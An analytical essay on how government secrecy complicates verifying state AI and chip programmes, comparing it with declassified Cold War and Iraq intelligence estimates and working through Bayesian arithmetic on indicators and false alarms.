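# How secrecy affects the verification of state-run AI and semiconductor programmes

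## What outsiders try to estimate, and what secrecy hides

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. States have more than fifty years of experience verifying nuclear weapons agreements, and researchers are now studying whether verification could also apply to artificial intelligence (AI) and the semiconductor chips it runs on. Much of this technology comes from state-run programmes, meaning work that a government owns, directs or coordinates, including what companies do on its behalf. Governments often keep such programmes secret, but their rivals still have to judge how far the work has come, whether or not a treaty exists.

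China's push for self-reliance in chips and AI runs through the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping created in 2023. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that it publishes neither its budgets nor its plans. Washington is going ahead with a rule that will require data centres abroad to get a licence before supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. The rule's effect on those firms depends on how good China's own chips are, which American officials have to estimate, and published assessments differ widely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control AI chips, cites one author who places Chinese chipmaking "generations behind" in key segments and another who sees domestic chips approaching parity with recent Western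 designs. It also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival's own innovation, so a wrong estimate could lead Washington to set controls that help China catch up.

The two estimates of how advanced the programme is could both be right, because the low one concerns manufacturing equipment and the high one concerns finished chips.

### Existence, size, capability and purpose

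Outsiders may try to work out whether a programme exists, how large it is, how capable its products are, or what it is for. A government can hide some of these much more easily than others.

Size is the hardest thing to hide, at least for the largest projects. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that an all-out American national project might command about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 (a unit that expresses mixed AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same total performance). These would draw 7.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's average of 5.7. Nobody could conceal a single site of that size, but an outsider could still misjudge its computing power. The power estimate is based on chips becoming 40% more energy-efficient every year and running at 40% utilisation. An observer who measured the power correctly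 but assumed ordinary H100 servers at full load would infer a little over 5 million H100-equivalents, missing four-fifths of the computing power.

Whether outsiders can detect a secret AI project depends on its size. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop around half of them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world, so small secret research is nearly undetectable. Such research is of limited use by itself, however, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A team that wants to reach the frontier must eventually test at a scale where others may notice.

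A programme's capability is harder to estimate than its size because capability depends on software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Outsiders can test the models a developer releases, but they have to judge in-house models from their inputs (chips, power and people). The capability a team gets from those inputs depends on methods it can keep secret.

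The purpose of computing leaves the least physical evidence, because the same chips can be used for online shopping or military work, and a photograph of a data centre would not show which. Buckley and Barnes recount an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out Nvidia chips, may have aided a laboratory with links to China's military through the internet company Alibaba. Alibaba calls any suggestion that it serves the military groundless.

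Analysts who estimate purpose rely on speeches and policy documents instead. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as pursuing other goals because of industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. Chan works at Brookings, so these are closer to one interpretation than to two independent ones. The interpretation is reasonable, but intentions can change much faster than factories can. Even stated commitments may leave little to check. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury secretary described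 it on television, but it appears in no written statement from the talks.

### Covert, opaque and private programmes

A government hides the existence of a covert programme, so outsiders have to search for it, possibly across a whole country. When a programme is opaque, outsiders know it exists and often know where it is, but they don't know how far it has got, so they have to measure its progress.

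Officials who spoke anonymously to Buckley and Barnes describe a covert campaign by China's main spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, to acquire advanced chips and intelligence about them, partly by helping Chinese companies smuggle. The campaign is at least two years old, and the team in charge reports directly to the minister. These officials serve or served governments outside China, several of them presumably rivals, and Beijing has dismissed the related espionage allegations as fabrication. The campaign fits the definition of a covert programme only partly, because the minister has written openly about its goal, which he calls an "anti-blockade struggle", while the team and its methods were kept secret. The obvious American example is the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Scher uses a secret AI version of it to illustrate the covert state actor that verifiers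 would have to worry about.

The Central Science and Technology Commission is opaque, and so is part of the American government's voluntary programme for testing AI models. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has a key role in the programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

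How much a government hides is separate from how much it controls. The ministry's chip campaign is state-run in the narrowest sense, with government officers doing the work. In state-coordinated programmes, the government steers but companies keep their own assets. Examples include China's planned nationwide AI computing network and the Genesis Mission, a White House science programme. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the chip designer AMD are putting more than $1 billion into the Genesis Mission, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026).

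Firms also keep quiet about some of their work, for their own reasons or their customers'. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records of the US military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which Biddle's outlet had to sue to obtain. An American court can order that kind of disclosure, but a foreign government trying to estimate the same work has no such route, and an outsider estimating Alibaba's has even less to work with.

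### How developers build an AI system

The work runs roughly in this order, though the steps overlap.

1. The developer obtains chips, usually thousands of specialised processors. Purchases and shipments generate paperwork, and analysts can sometimes spot smuggling routes in trade statistics.
2. It installs them in a data centre. Construction is visible from above, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that social media posts and news reports could give away a hidden site. The window can be short: Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months.
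3. It connects electricity. Large sites need substations and power lines, and sometimes their own generating plant.
4. It hires researchers. Scher's rough estimate is that tens of thousands of people worldwide matter to frontier development. They change jobs, talk, keep notes and occasionally become whistleblowers.
5. It trains the model, which means running enormous numbers of calculations to adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs are good. From outside, this looks like a data centre using power. Power readings might in principle separate training from everyday use of a finished model, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that this would probably be difficult against a state that is trying to deceive.
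6. It releases the model, or does not. Release is the most informative step, since anyone with access can test the product. A developer that uses its model only internally, for example to speed up its own AI research, delays the visible effects.

The traces thin out just where the outsider's interest peaks. Steps one to three involve tonnes of equipment. The training run produces a file.

### How manufacturers build a chip

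Chip production is more physical, and more of it passes through a few firms. Engineers first design the circuit with specialised software, mainly from three companies (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA). They also need a design kit specific to the factory that will make the chip. This work leaves traces in licences and support requests, which are visible to the suppliers but not in satellite images.

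The factory, or fab, then prints the circuit onto a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. In this step, called lithography, light passes through or reflects off a patterned mask and leaves an image in a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines, though China has a prototype. An order for an EUV machine is a strong clue for outsiders because they have only one seller to watch.

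Fabs are large and slow to build, and they use a lot of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a judgement that methods for monitoring new fab construction are close to ready. Outsiders cannot see yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose sixty large processors fit on a wafer and a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month. Satellite images of the building would not show whether the yield was 20%, which gives 120,000 working chips a month, or 60%, which gives 360,000.

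Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and is often the part in shortest supply. Outsiders can learn something from memory purchases, but more from the finished product. A rival can buy a commercial chip, take it apart and infer much about its performance, but cannot do this with a chip that goes only to government laboratories.

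### What one sign is worth

Each of these traces is a possible indicator, meaning something observable that is more likely if a hidden activity is taking place than if it is not. This is a weak condition, so outsiders who rely on indicators can miss a real programme or raise a false alarm about one that does not exist.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that an inspection system designed around declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspectors could confirm that what a government declared was true without learning whether it had left anything out. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons while under inspection. Despite these failures, in every case that Baker counts, the programme came to light or the government gave it up before it had a weapon.

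False alarms are easier to underrate, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a given site houses a secret AI project. She then sees a sign, say an unexplained new power line, that appears in 90% of real cases and in 10% of innocent ones. Out of 1,000 such sites, 50 would be real and 45 of those would show the sign. The other 950 would be innocent, and 95 of those would show it too. So 140 sites show the sign and 45 of them are real:

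0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%

With a starting probability of 5%, a sign that seems 90% reliable still leaves the odds at two to one against. The table keeps the same starting probability and varies the quality of the sign.

| Sign appears in real cases | Sign appears in innocent cases | Probability if she sees it | Probability if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
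| 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 10% | 34% | 0% |
| 90% | 1% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 14% | 4% |

When she does see the sign, her estimate would be barely higher if the sign appeared in every real case, but much higher if it appeared in only 1% of innocent cases instead of 10%. When concealment succeeds, as in the bottom row, the sign appears in only 30% of real cases. Not finding it then lowers her estimate only from 5% to 4%, so its absence is hardly evidence at all.

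A second sign as strong as the first would raise the estimate from 32% to 81%, but only if the two signs are independent. A new power line and a new cooling plant are not independent, since any large data centre needs both. The result also depends on the starting estimate of 5%, which is a judgement that nobody can look up. The same single sign would raise a starting estimate of 1% to 8%, and one of 20% to 69%, so two honest analysts can reach very different conclusions from the same photograph.

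Secrecy is a poor indicator of illegal activity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity can reveal other strategic information, so governments with nothing illegal to hide also have reasons to withhold them.

### How AI differs from nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors can look for some signs that innocent objects rarely produce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between Washington and Moscow told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. AI chips emit no such signal, so a crate of them can cross a border without setting off a detector. If someone does find the crate, it most likely has a lawful explanation, since cloud companies, universities and banks also use these chips. In the table,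 most AI indicators therefore have a high figure in the second column.

AI software also differs from enriched uranium, which stays scarce after it is made. A thief or an ally can copy a finished model's weights and leave the original in place. The largest models fill terabytes, which may make an unauthorised copy somewhat easier to notice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, identifies the release of trained weights as a danger that has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

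*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that AI development is "fundamentally unverifiable" because copying and covert training are easy. This is true of copied weights and of experiments on eight chips, but it is too broad a claim about frontier development, which by the paper's own figures costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending on that scale buys things that people can count. Like uranium, chips are expensive and countable, and they come from few suppliers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Baker therefore argues that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying large-scale AI training would shrink to a size that nuclear arms control has managed before. His argument covers training on thousands of specialised chips and assumes that inspectors get access to them.

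Detection also depends on training staying concentrated in a few places. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, on machines spread across continents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if such methods keep scaling, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips from the factory onwards than into hunting for secret data centres. Developers may become able to train large models across many small sites, but the supply of chips still passes through a few companies.

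## Declassified records: estimates of secret weapons programmes

Governments have declassified many old estimates of secret weapons programmes, which can now be checked against what tests, defectors, confessions and an invasion later revealed. Most estimates of today's chip and AI programmes cannot yet be checked in this way. The declassified record contains both overestimates and underestimates, beginning with a bad underestimate. Many people expect mostly overestimates, because a frightened government assumes the worst about what it cannot see.

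### The Soviet atomic bomb

Between 1946 and 1949, American intelligence analysts narrowed their forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, but made it less accurate. In October 1946 they predicted that a bomb would be ready for production between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that by December 1947 they doubted a bomb could come before 1953. From July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated both on 24 August 1949. The Soviets tested their first bomb five days later. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the CIA's analysts gave the mid-1953 date again about three weeks after the explosion, three days before President Truman announced the test.

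Soviet security had cut off the scientific papers the analysts hoped to read, so they turned to uranium, which they thought they could measure. The United States controlled nearly all the world's rich ore. Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2% uranium, and pre-war geological surveys suggested there was little of it. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. Western governments had also restricted exports of uranium-processing equipment, and a report of March 1948 relied heavily on the assumption that these restrictions were working.

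Meanwhile an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when all of American industry made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, had no use except in turning uranium ore into metal. Analysts calculated from the shipments that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, which would have used up all the uranium they were thought to have in under four years. This conflicted with the geological estimate, but the analysts kept that estimate and concluded that the Soviets had started a programme too big for their ore. In July 1947 the informant produced shipping papers that showed the calcium going to a Soviet uranium plant, and later that year the CIA tested samples and found them suitable for uranium production. In December the forecast moved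 further into the future.

By the measure in the earlier table, the calcium was a nearly ideal indicator because it would almost never appear in an innocent case. It made little difference, though, to analysts who were already sure of a fact that ruled out what it indicated.

Steury also blames the analysts' use of America's wartime project as a timetable, a form of mirror imaging, or assuming that a rival will do what one would do oneself. The analysts supposed that by June 1947 the Soviets had, at best, a small pilot reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". Steury objects that they made no allowance for Soviet spies, captured German scientists or the certainty that a bomb would work.

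The dates suggest that the method was better than he allows. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. The American timetable was almost exactly right, but the analysts counted from a date five months too late. Their bigger error was to add another three and a half years to the most probable date because of the supposed uranium shortage.

The analysts made a related mistake about how the Soviets would produce fuel for a bomb. A declassified paper at the National Security Archive describes "definite proof" of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need. The analysts calculated that if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough fuel for a bomb before mid-1951. The calculation may well have been right, but the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor.

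Steury suggests that nobody connected the evidence because analysts trained as scientists trusted surveys over informants. He notes that none of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The historian Vince Houghton, whose book Jackson summarises in *Book Review Roundtable*, emphasises organisation: the wartime effort to track Germany's bomb project succeeded because one general ran all of it, and the effort against the Soviets had no such central control. That may explain the neglect, but the Bitterfeld calcium report reached the right analysts, who did the arithmetic and then set the answer aside. In July 1950, months after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing on atomic secrets, the CIA also still held that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American project.

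### The missile gap and the decade after it

In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy, according to a *Foreign Policy* article retold by the Russian-language outlet Minval. The Air Force based the figure on what Soviet factories could produce. In September 1961, with the first reconnaissance satellites returning film, a new national estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

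The factories could perhaps have built hundreds of intercontinental missiles, but the Soviet leadership chose not to order them. Assuming that a rival will build everything he can is worst-case reasoning, and the military had obvious motives for it. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, points out that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also did what he could to make his missile programme look larger than it was. A third cause was overcorrection for a previous mistake. Earlier in 1957, American officials had learned in secret that they had underestimated how soon the Soviets could test such a missile. Sputnik, the first satellite, then made the error public, and the estimates became too high.

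The missile gap was an overestimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles, but in the same years, Wohlstetter notes, the Americans greatly underestimated the shorter-range missiles that the Soviets aimed at Europe. By 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out. American planners had assumed that the Soviets cared most about striking America.

The embarrassment convinced many people that Washington always exaggerates. Wohlstetter tested this belief using the US defence secretary's annual statements from 1962 onwards. He collected all 51 long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers whose target dates had passed by mid-1972, leaving out short-term predictions that covered little more than the completion of launchers already under construction. Each prediction had a low and a high figure, and he compared both with what the Soviets actually deployed.

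Across 51 predictions, the low figure never exceeded the real number, the middle of the range exceeded it twice, and the high figure exceeded it only nine times. For intercontinental missiles, the middle of the range averaged 67% of the real total. This percentage makes the predictions look more accurate than they were, because much of the total already existed when the forecasters made them. Wohlstetter also compared only the increases, and found that the actual increase was three times the predicted one for intercontinental missiles and about twice the predicted one for missiles on submarines.

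The predictions Wohlstetter had excluded were far more accurate. For launchers that the Soviets had already started to build, American estimates averaged 3% too low for intercontinental missiles and 2% too high for submarine missiles. The Americans' main errors were about what the Soviet government would decide next, and he thinks the cause was mirror imaging, the assumption that the Soviets reasoned as Americans did. Many American strategists believed that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, and the Soviets had about that many in 1964–65. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1965 that nothing indicated the Soviets wanted a force as large as America's, but two years later they had 570 missiles.

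Wohlstetter was arguing a case, and the 51 predictions he counted are closer to one repeated mistake than to 51 separate trials, because the same officials made them year after year using the same theory. His series also begins just after the missile gap was discredited, so it excludes the most famous overestimates. The "actual" numbers are later American estimates, although those were probably good for silos and submarines. He does refute the claim that the Americans invariably overestimated the Soviet force, since they underestimated it for a decade, during which it remained secret.

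### Iraq in 1991 and in 2002

Iraq had promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and international inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After Israel bombed one of Iraq's reactors in 1981, Iraq began working in secret to enrich uranium. Western agencies noticed that it was trying to buy centrifuge parts abroad, and American analysts thought a bomb was years away. They missed Iraq's main enrichment effort, which used calutrons, machines with huge magnets that separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones.

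The United States enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb with calutrons, then abandoned them as wasteful and released much of the design. Hardly anyone expected another country to adopt the discarded method. But it suited Iraq, whose engineers could build much of the equipment at home and needed fewer of the specialised imports that foreign agencies watched. Inspectors discovered Iraq's calutrons only in 1991, after the country lost the Gulf War and had to let them in.

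American intelligence agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in October 2002, when they judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the nuclear case rested on strong aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which the CIA took for centrifuge parts. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes suited artillery rockets better. Iraq already made rockets from similar tubes, so it would have wanted more of them with or without a nuclear programme. The agencies' claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories came largely from one defector, who had invented his story. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

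After missing the calutrons, analysts were determined not to be fooled again. An empty site now counted for little in Iraq's favour, because Iraq might have hidden the equipment. That reasoning is fair for a single search but gets weaker as searches add up. If a programme exists and each search has only a 5% chance of finding anything, fifty independent searches would all come up empty about 8% of the time (0.95^50). Searches are never fully independent, since a government can move equipment between sites, but inspectors visited hundreds of Iraqi sites between November 2002 and the invasion, and the US government barely changed its view.

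Iraq also contributed to the mistake. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of three countries' intelligence records, notes that Baghdad had misled inspectors before and was still cooperating poorly with them. It also attributes the American error partly to Iraq's deliberate vagueness about its weapons, which was meant to deter Iran. Unlike Khrushchev, who had exaggerated a small force, Iraq had no such weapons left, but it had reasons not to make that too clear.

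### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans states from developing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it does not provide for inspectors. The Soviet government then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western agencies suspected a violation but did not realise how large the programme was.

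One very strong clue came in the spring of 1979, when anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The US government publicly doubted this, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and some other American scientists found the explanation plausible, since anthrax does spread through meat. In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

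By then, a defector and an official admission had answered the main questions about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for so long partly because vaccine plants and germ-weapon plants use much the same equipment. Western beliefs about Soviet motives probably mattered too. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 after deciding that they had little military value, and it was easy to suppose that the Soviets had reached the same conclusion. Soviet officials also assumed that their rival thought as they did, and wrongly believed that the Americans still had a secret programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy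 head, later said that he had believed this until he toured the former American sites in late 1991.

### Does secrecy lead to overestimates?

Four of the six episodes so far involved underestimates, if Wohlstetter's decade is counted separately from the missile gap. This is weak evidence that underestimates are more common, because these are famous cases, which people pick for their drama. Several researchers have tried to count more systematically.

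The strongest support for the common view comes from the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, who published an article on American misestimates in 2014. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper with the same subtitle, examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. The paper attributed this mainly to policy, and less to culture and organisation. In *Weapons grade*, Koch reports that Montgomery counted nine overestimates in 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. According to Montgomery, warnings about North Korea became more dire as its relations with Washington worsened.

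North Korea is hard to classify because researchers can only code a case by what has become known so far. Koch reports that in 2010 Montgomery doubted the American claim that the country was running a uranium enrichment programme. In November of that year, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with what looked like 2,000 centrifuges. This makes "overestimate" a risky label for the warnings of 2002, though it does not prove that they were accurate.

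Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite result. He compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War, and reports in Good Authority that the British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time. Among the errors agencies made since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

The findings conflict partly because Montgomery counted countries and Bollfrass counted estimates. An agency may write dozens of estimates about one country, so nine countries with one overestimate each could account for a small share of all estimates. But nine overestimates at Bollfrass's ratio imply ninety underestimates, and there would have to be about a thousand estimates for those 99 errors to make up less than a tenth of the total. The difference in period probably explains more of the conflict. Bollfrass covered only the Cold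 War, while Montgomery's overestimates include alarms about Libya, North Korea and Iran, many of which came later. The two may also have used different thresholds for counting an estimate as wrong.

In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded a nuclear device five years and four months later. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* accepts that the prediction was correct if taken literally, but a minister who had relied on it would have been surprised in 1974. The committee had also promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer warning of a full-scale underground test. It gave no warning, although it had said that India could probably hide a mere demonstration.

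| Study | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wohlstetter | 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers | 1962–71 | Middle of the range too high in 2 |
| Montgomery, in Koch | 16 countries' nuclear programmes | 1940s–1990s | Overestimated in 9 |
| Bollfrass, in Good Authority | Intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes | Cold War | US and British estimates over 90% correct; since the 1960s, ten underestimates for each overestimate |
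| *Learning to Predict Proliferation* | Nearly 200 US assessments of nuclear intentions | 1957–66 | Close to 80% of testable ones correct |

The study in the last row, *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), found that American assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, and attributes the improvement to the agencies learning from their early failures. Such high accuracy should be discounted somewhat because most countries never try to build a bomb. An analyst who always answered "no" would be right most of the time but would miss every country that did try.

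These cases don't support the idea that secrecy by itself pushes estimates up, because the direction of the error depends on how analysts fill the gaps in their information. In 1949 they assumed a uranium shortage and underestimated, while in the late 1950s they relied on factory capacity and overestimated. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which looks closely at India and Argentina, found that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race, in which case they tended to assume that a country would answer its rival's programme with one of its own.

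Mirror imaging can also push an estimate either way, as the work of Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, helps to show. In *Seeking the Bomb* he classified states by how they pursued nuclear weapons. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, sets out the coding as a series of questions about whether the state faces an acute threat, whether a great power guarantees its security, and whether there is agreement at home on getting the bomb. States that fail to qualify at one of these steps "hedge", keeping the option open without building anything. Of the rest, those too strong for others to stop "sprint", those with a powerful protector pursue the bomb under its protection, and those with neither advantage hide. According to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, at least 29 countries made some effort to get nuclear weapons, 19 of them tried to build bombs and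 10 succeeded. Narang's model puts over 85% of the historical cases in the right category.

Narang complains that people imagine every nuclear programme as a small Manhattan Project, when only the United States and the Soviet Union had one. This would explain why the American timetable fitted the Soviet programme so well. A state that hides its programme gives up speed for secrecy, because it may have to buy parts through middlemen or keep its sites small. An analyst who assumes it is moving as fast as it can will expect the bomb too early. The habit of thought that led analysts to overlook Iraq's calutrons could therefore also make them overestimate the speed of the next hidden programme.

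### Programmes that nobody found

Most of the states that hid their nuclear weapons programmes were caught, and Narang names Libya, Iraq and Syria. Syria was within weeks of finishing a reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007. South Africa is the one state that kept its programme hidden until it had a weapon. We know this for certain because its government announced it in 1993, after dismantling the bombs. If the government had said nothing, a researcher might now report that hiding has never worked.

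Every study of this kind leaves out programmes that nobody discovered. Suppose the record shows ten hidden programmes and outsiders caught nine of them in time, a success rate of 90%. If three more were never noticed, the true rate would be nine in thirteen, or 69%. Baker's finding that no undeclared programme under inspection went undetected long enough to produce a weapon has the same weakness. The number of undiscovered nuclear arsenals is probably close to zero, since a secret bomb deters no one and is hard to hide for decades. The number of undiscovered small programmes that governments started and then dropped could be considerable. Shaw adds that Narang studied only states known to have considered the bomb, so his theory does not cover the majority, which apparently never did.

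Public attention also distorts the record. Bollfrass points out that parliamentary inquiries and journalists investigate intelligence failures and have little reason to look into the years when analysts were right. Someone who knows the subject from inquiries will think the agencies are less accurate than they are.

Some false alarms are also missing from the record. A missed programme tends to be discovered eventually, because a bomb goes off or a scientist defects. Proving that a programme never existed requires searching everywhere it could have been, which in Iraq took an invasion. Without such a search, a false alarm can remain a suspicion for decades, and researchers cannot count it as an error.

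## Declassified records: Western estimates of Soviet chips and computers

Western analysts knew that the Soviet Union made chips and computers, so through the 1970s and 1980s they estimated how far it lagged behind the American industry. Their estimates are the closest precedent for today's estimates of Chinese chips. The analysts were right that the Soviets were well behind and did not catch up. The length of the lag in years was much less certain, because it depended on what they chose to count.

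### An industry built on copying

The industry's centre was Zelenograd, a closed town near Moscow. According to Asia Times, Nikita Khrushchev developed it based on a proposal from two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, who had belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring and fled the United States.

In 1967 the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of mainframes (large computers that many people use at once). The copies, called Ryad, could run IBM's software, which saved the Soviets from writing most of their own. But the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) noted that the Soviets took longer to copy the System/360 than IBM had taken to develop it. Soviet chip designers also copied American products. Their KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified Intel 8080A and kept most of its part number.

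The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two Soviet programmes for acquiring Western technology. In one, a commission of defence-industry ministers listed samples and documents for the KGB and other collectors to obtain. In the other, the trade ministry and the intelligence services bought production equipment in bulk, legally and illegally. By the early 1980s the Soviets had more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. They and their allies may also have been importing as many as 100 million finished chips a year, which suggests that their own factories were not making enough good ones.

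### How analysts measured the lag

Soviet copying of American products made it easier to measure how far the Soviets lagged behind. An analyst who recognised the American original could work out the time between its release and the appearance of the Soviet copy. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret survey of the whole field, relies mainly on this method, comparing the first delivery dates of Soviet and American civilian products that did the same job.

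The method cannot date a chip that the Soviets designed themselves. An American firm received one such chip, the K587, in 1978, and the CIA concluded from evaluations of it that the Soviets could design their own microprocessors. The CIA also inferred from chip designs that Soviet factories had trouble making complicated chips. Many Soviet microprocessors split the work of one processor among several simpler chips, even in a type of circuit where Western firms had no reason to do this because a single chip was cheaper and more reliable.

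Analysts also collected brochures from trade fairs and read Soviet catalogues and technical journals, which listed more than fifty kinds of random-access memory chip. These sources tended to make the products look better than they were. The most widely quoted speed for the SM-4 minicomputer was 800,000 operations a second, but the CIA preferred a figure of 215,000, also from Soviet literature. A new minicomputer on display in Leipzig in 1983 did not work, and a new mainframe on display in Budapest that spring was a scale model. The CIA's long table of specifications for the Ryad-2 mainframes came with a warning that nobody had confirmed any of them on an actual machine.

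Émigrés and travelling scientists each knew a little of what the Soviets did not publish. Émigrés often linked Elbrus, a family of powerful Soviet computers, to missile defence. The CIA estimated that the Soviets had built between five and ten Elbrus machines a year since 1979, based on Soviet scientists' remarks and the machine's size. Censors removed many descriptions of sources before releasing these reports, so it is hard to tell how much an estimate relied on a single source.

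The best source on Soviet acquisitions was Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who evaluated stolen technology. French intelligence code-named him Farewell. Weiss recounts in *The Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov supplied 4,000 KGB documents, which France shared with the United States from 1981. Before then, Weiss and a few other American officials had suspected an organised campaign, but the people who set intelligence priorities told them there was no evidence of one, though nobody had asked the agencies to look for any.

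Vetrov's papers covered what Soviet collectors wanted, what they had obtained and what they still lacked. Such lists are good evidence of weakness, since a government has little reason to steal what it can make well, but they are less useful for estimating how many years behind it is. The collectors' success rate is also uncertain. Weiss writes that the KGB's technology branch met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that the Soviets fulfilled about one-third of the defence commission's requirements each year, some of them only partly. The figures may be compatible, because they cover different collectors and a request unmet one year could be met the next.

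Weiss also proposed using the lists to feed the Soviets altered products, and he says that doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment. He called the operation a great success, but he was judging his own idea. If his account is right, the lists became a less reliable guide to Soviet capability, because some of the items that collectors marked as acquired did not work.

### The estimates

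The CIA's 1985 survey gives different lags for different products:

| Product | Soviet lag by first delivery |
|---|---|
| Random-access memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |
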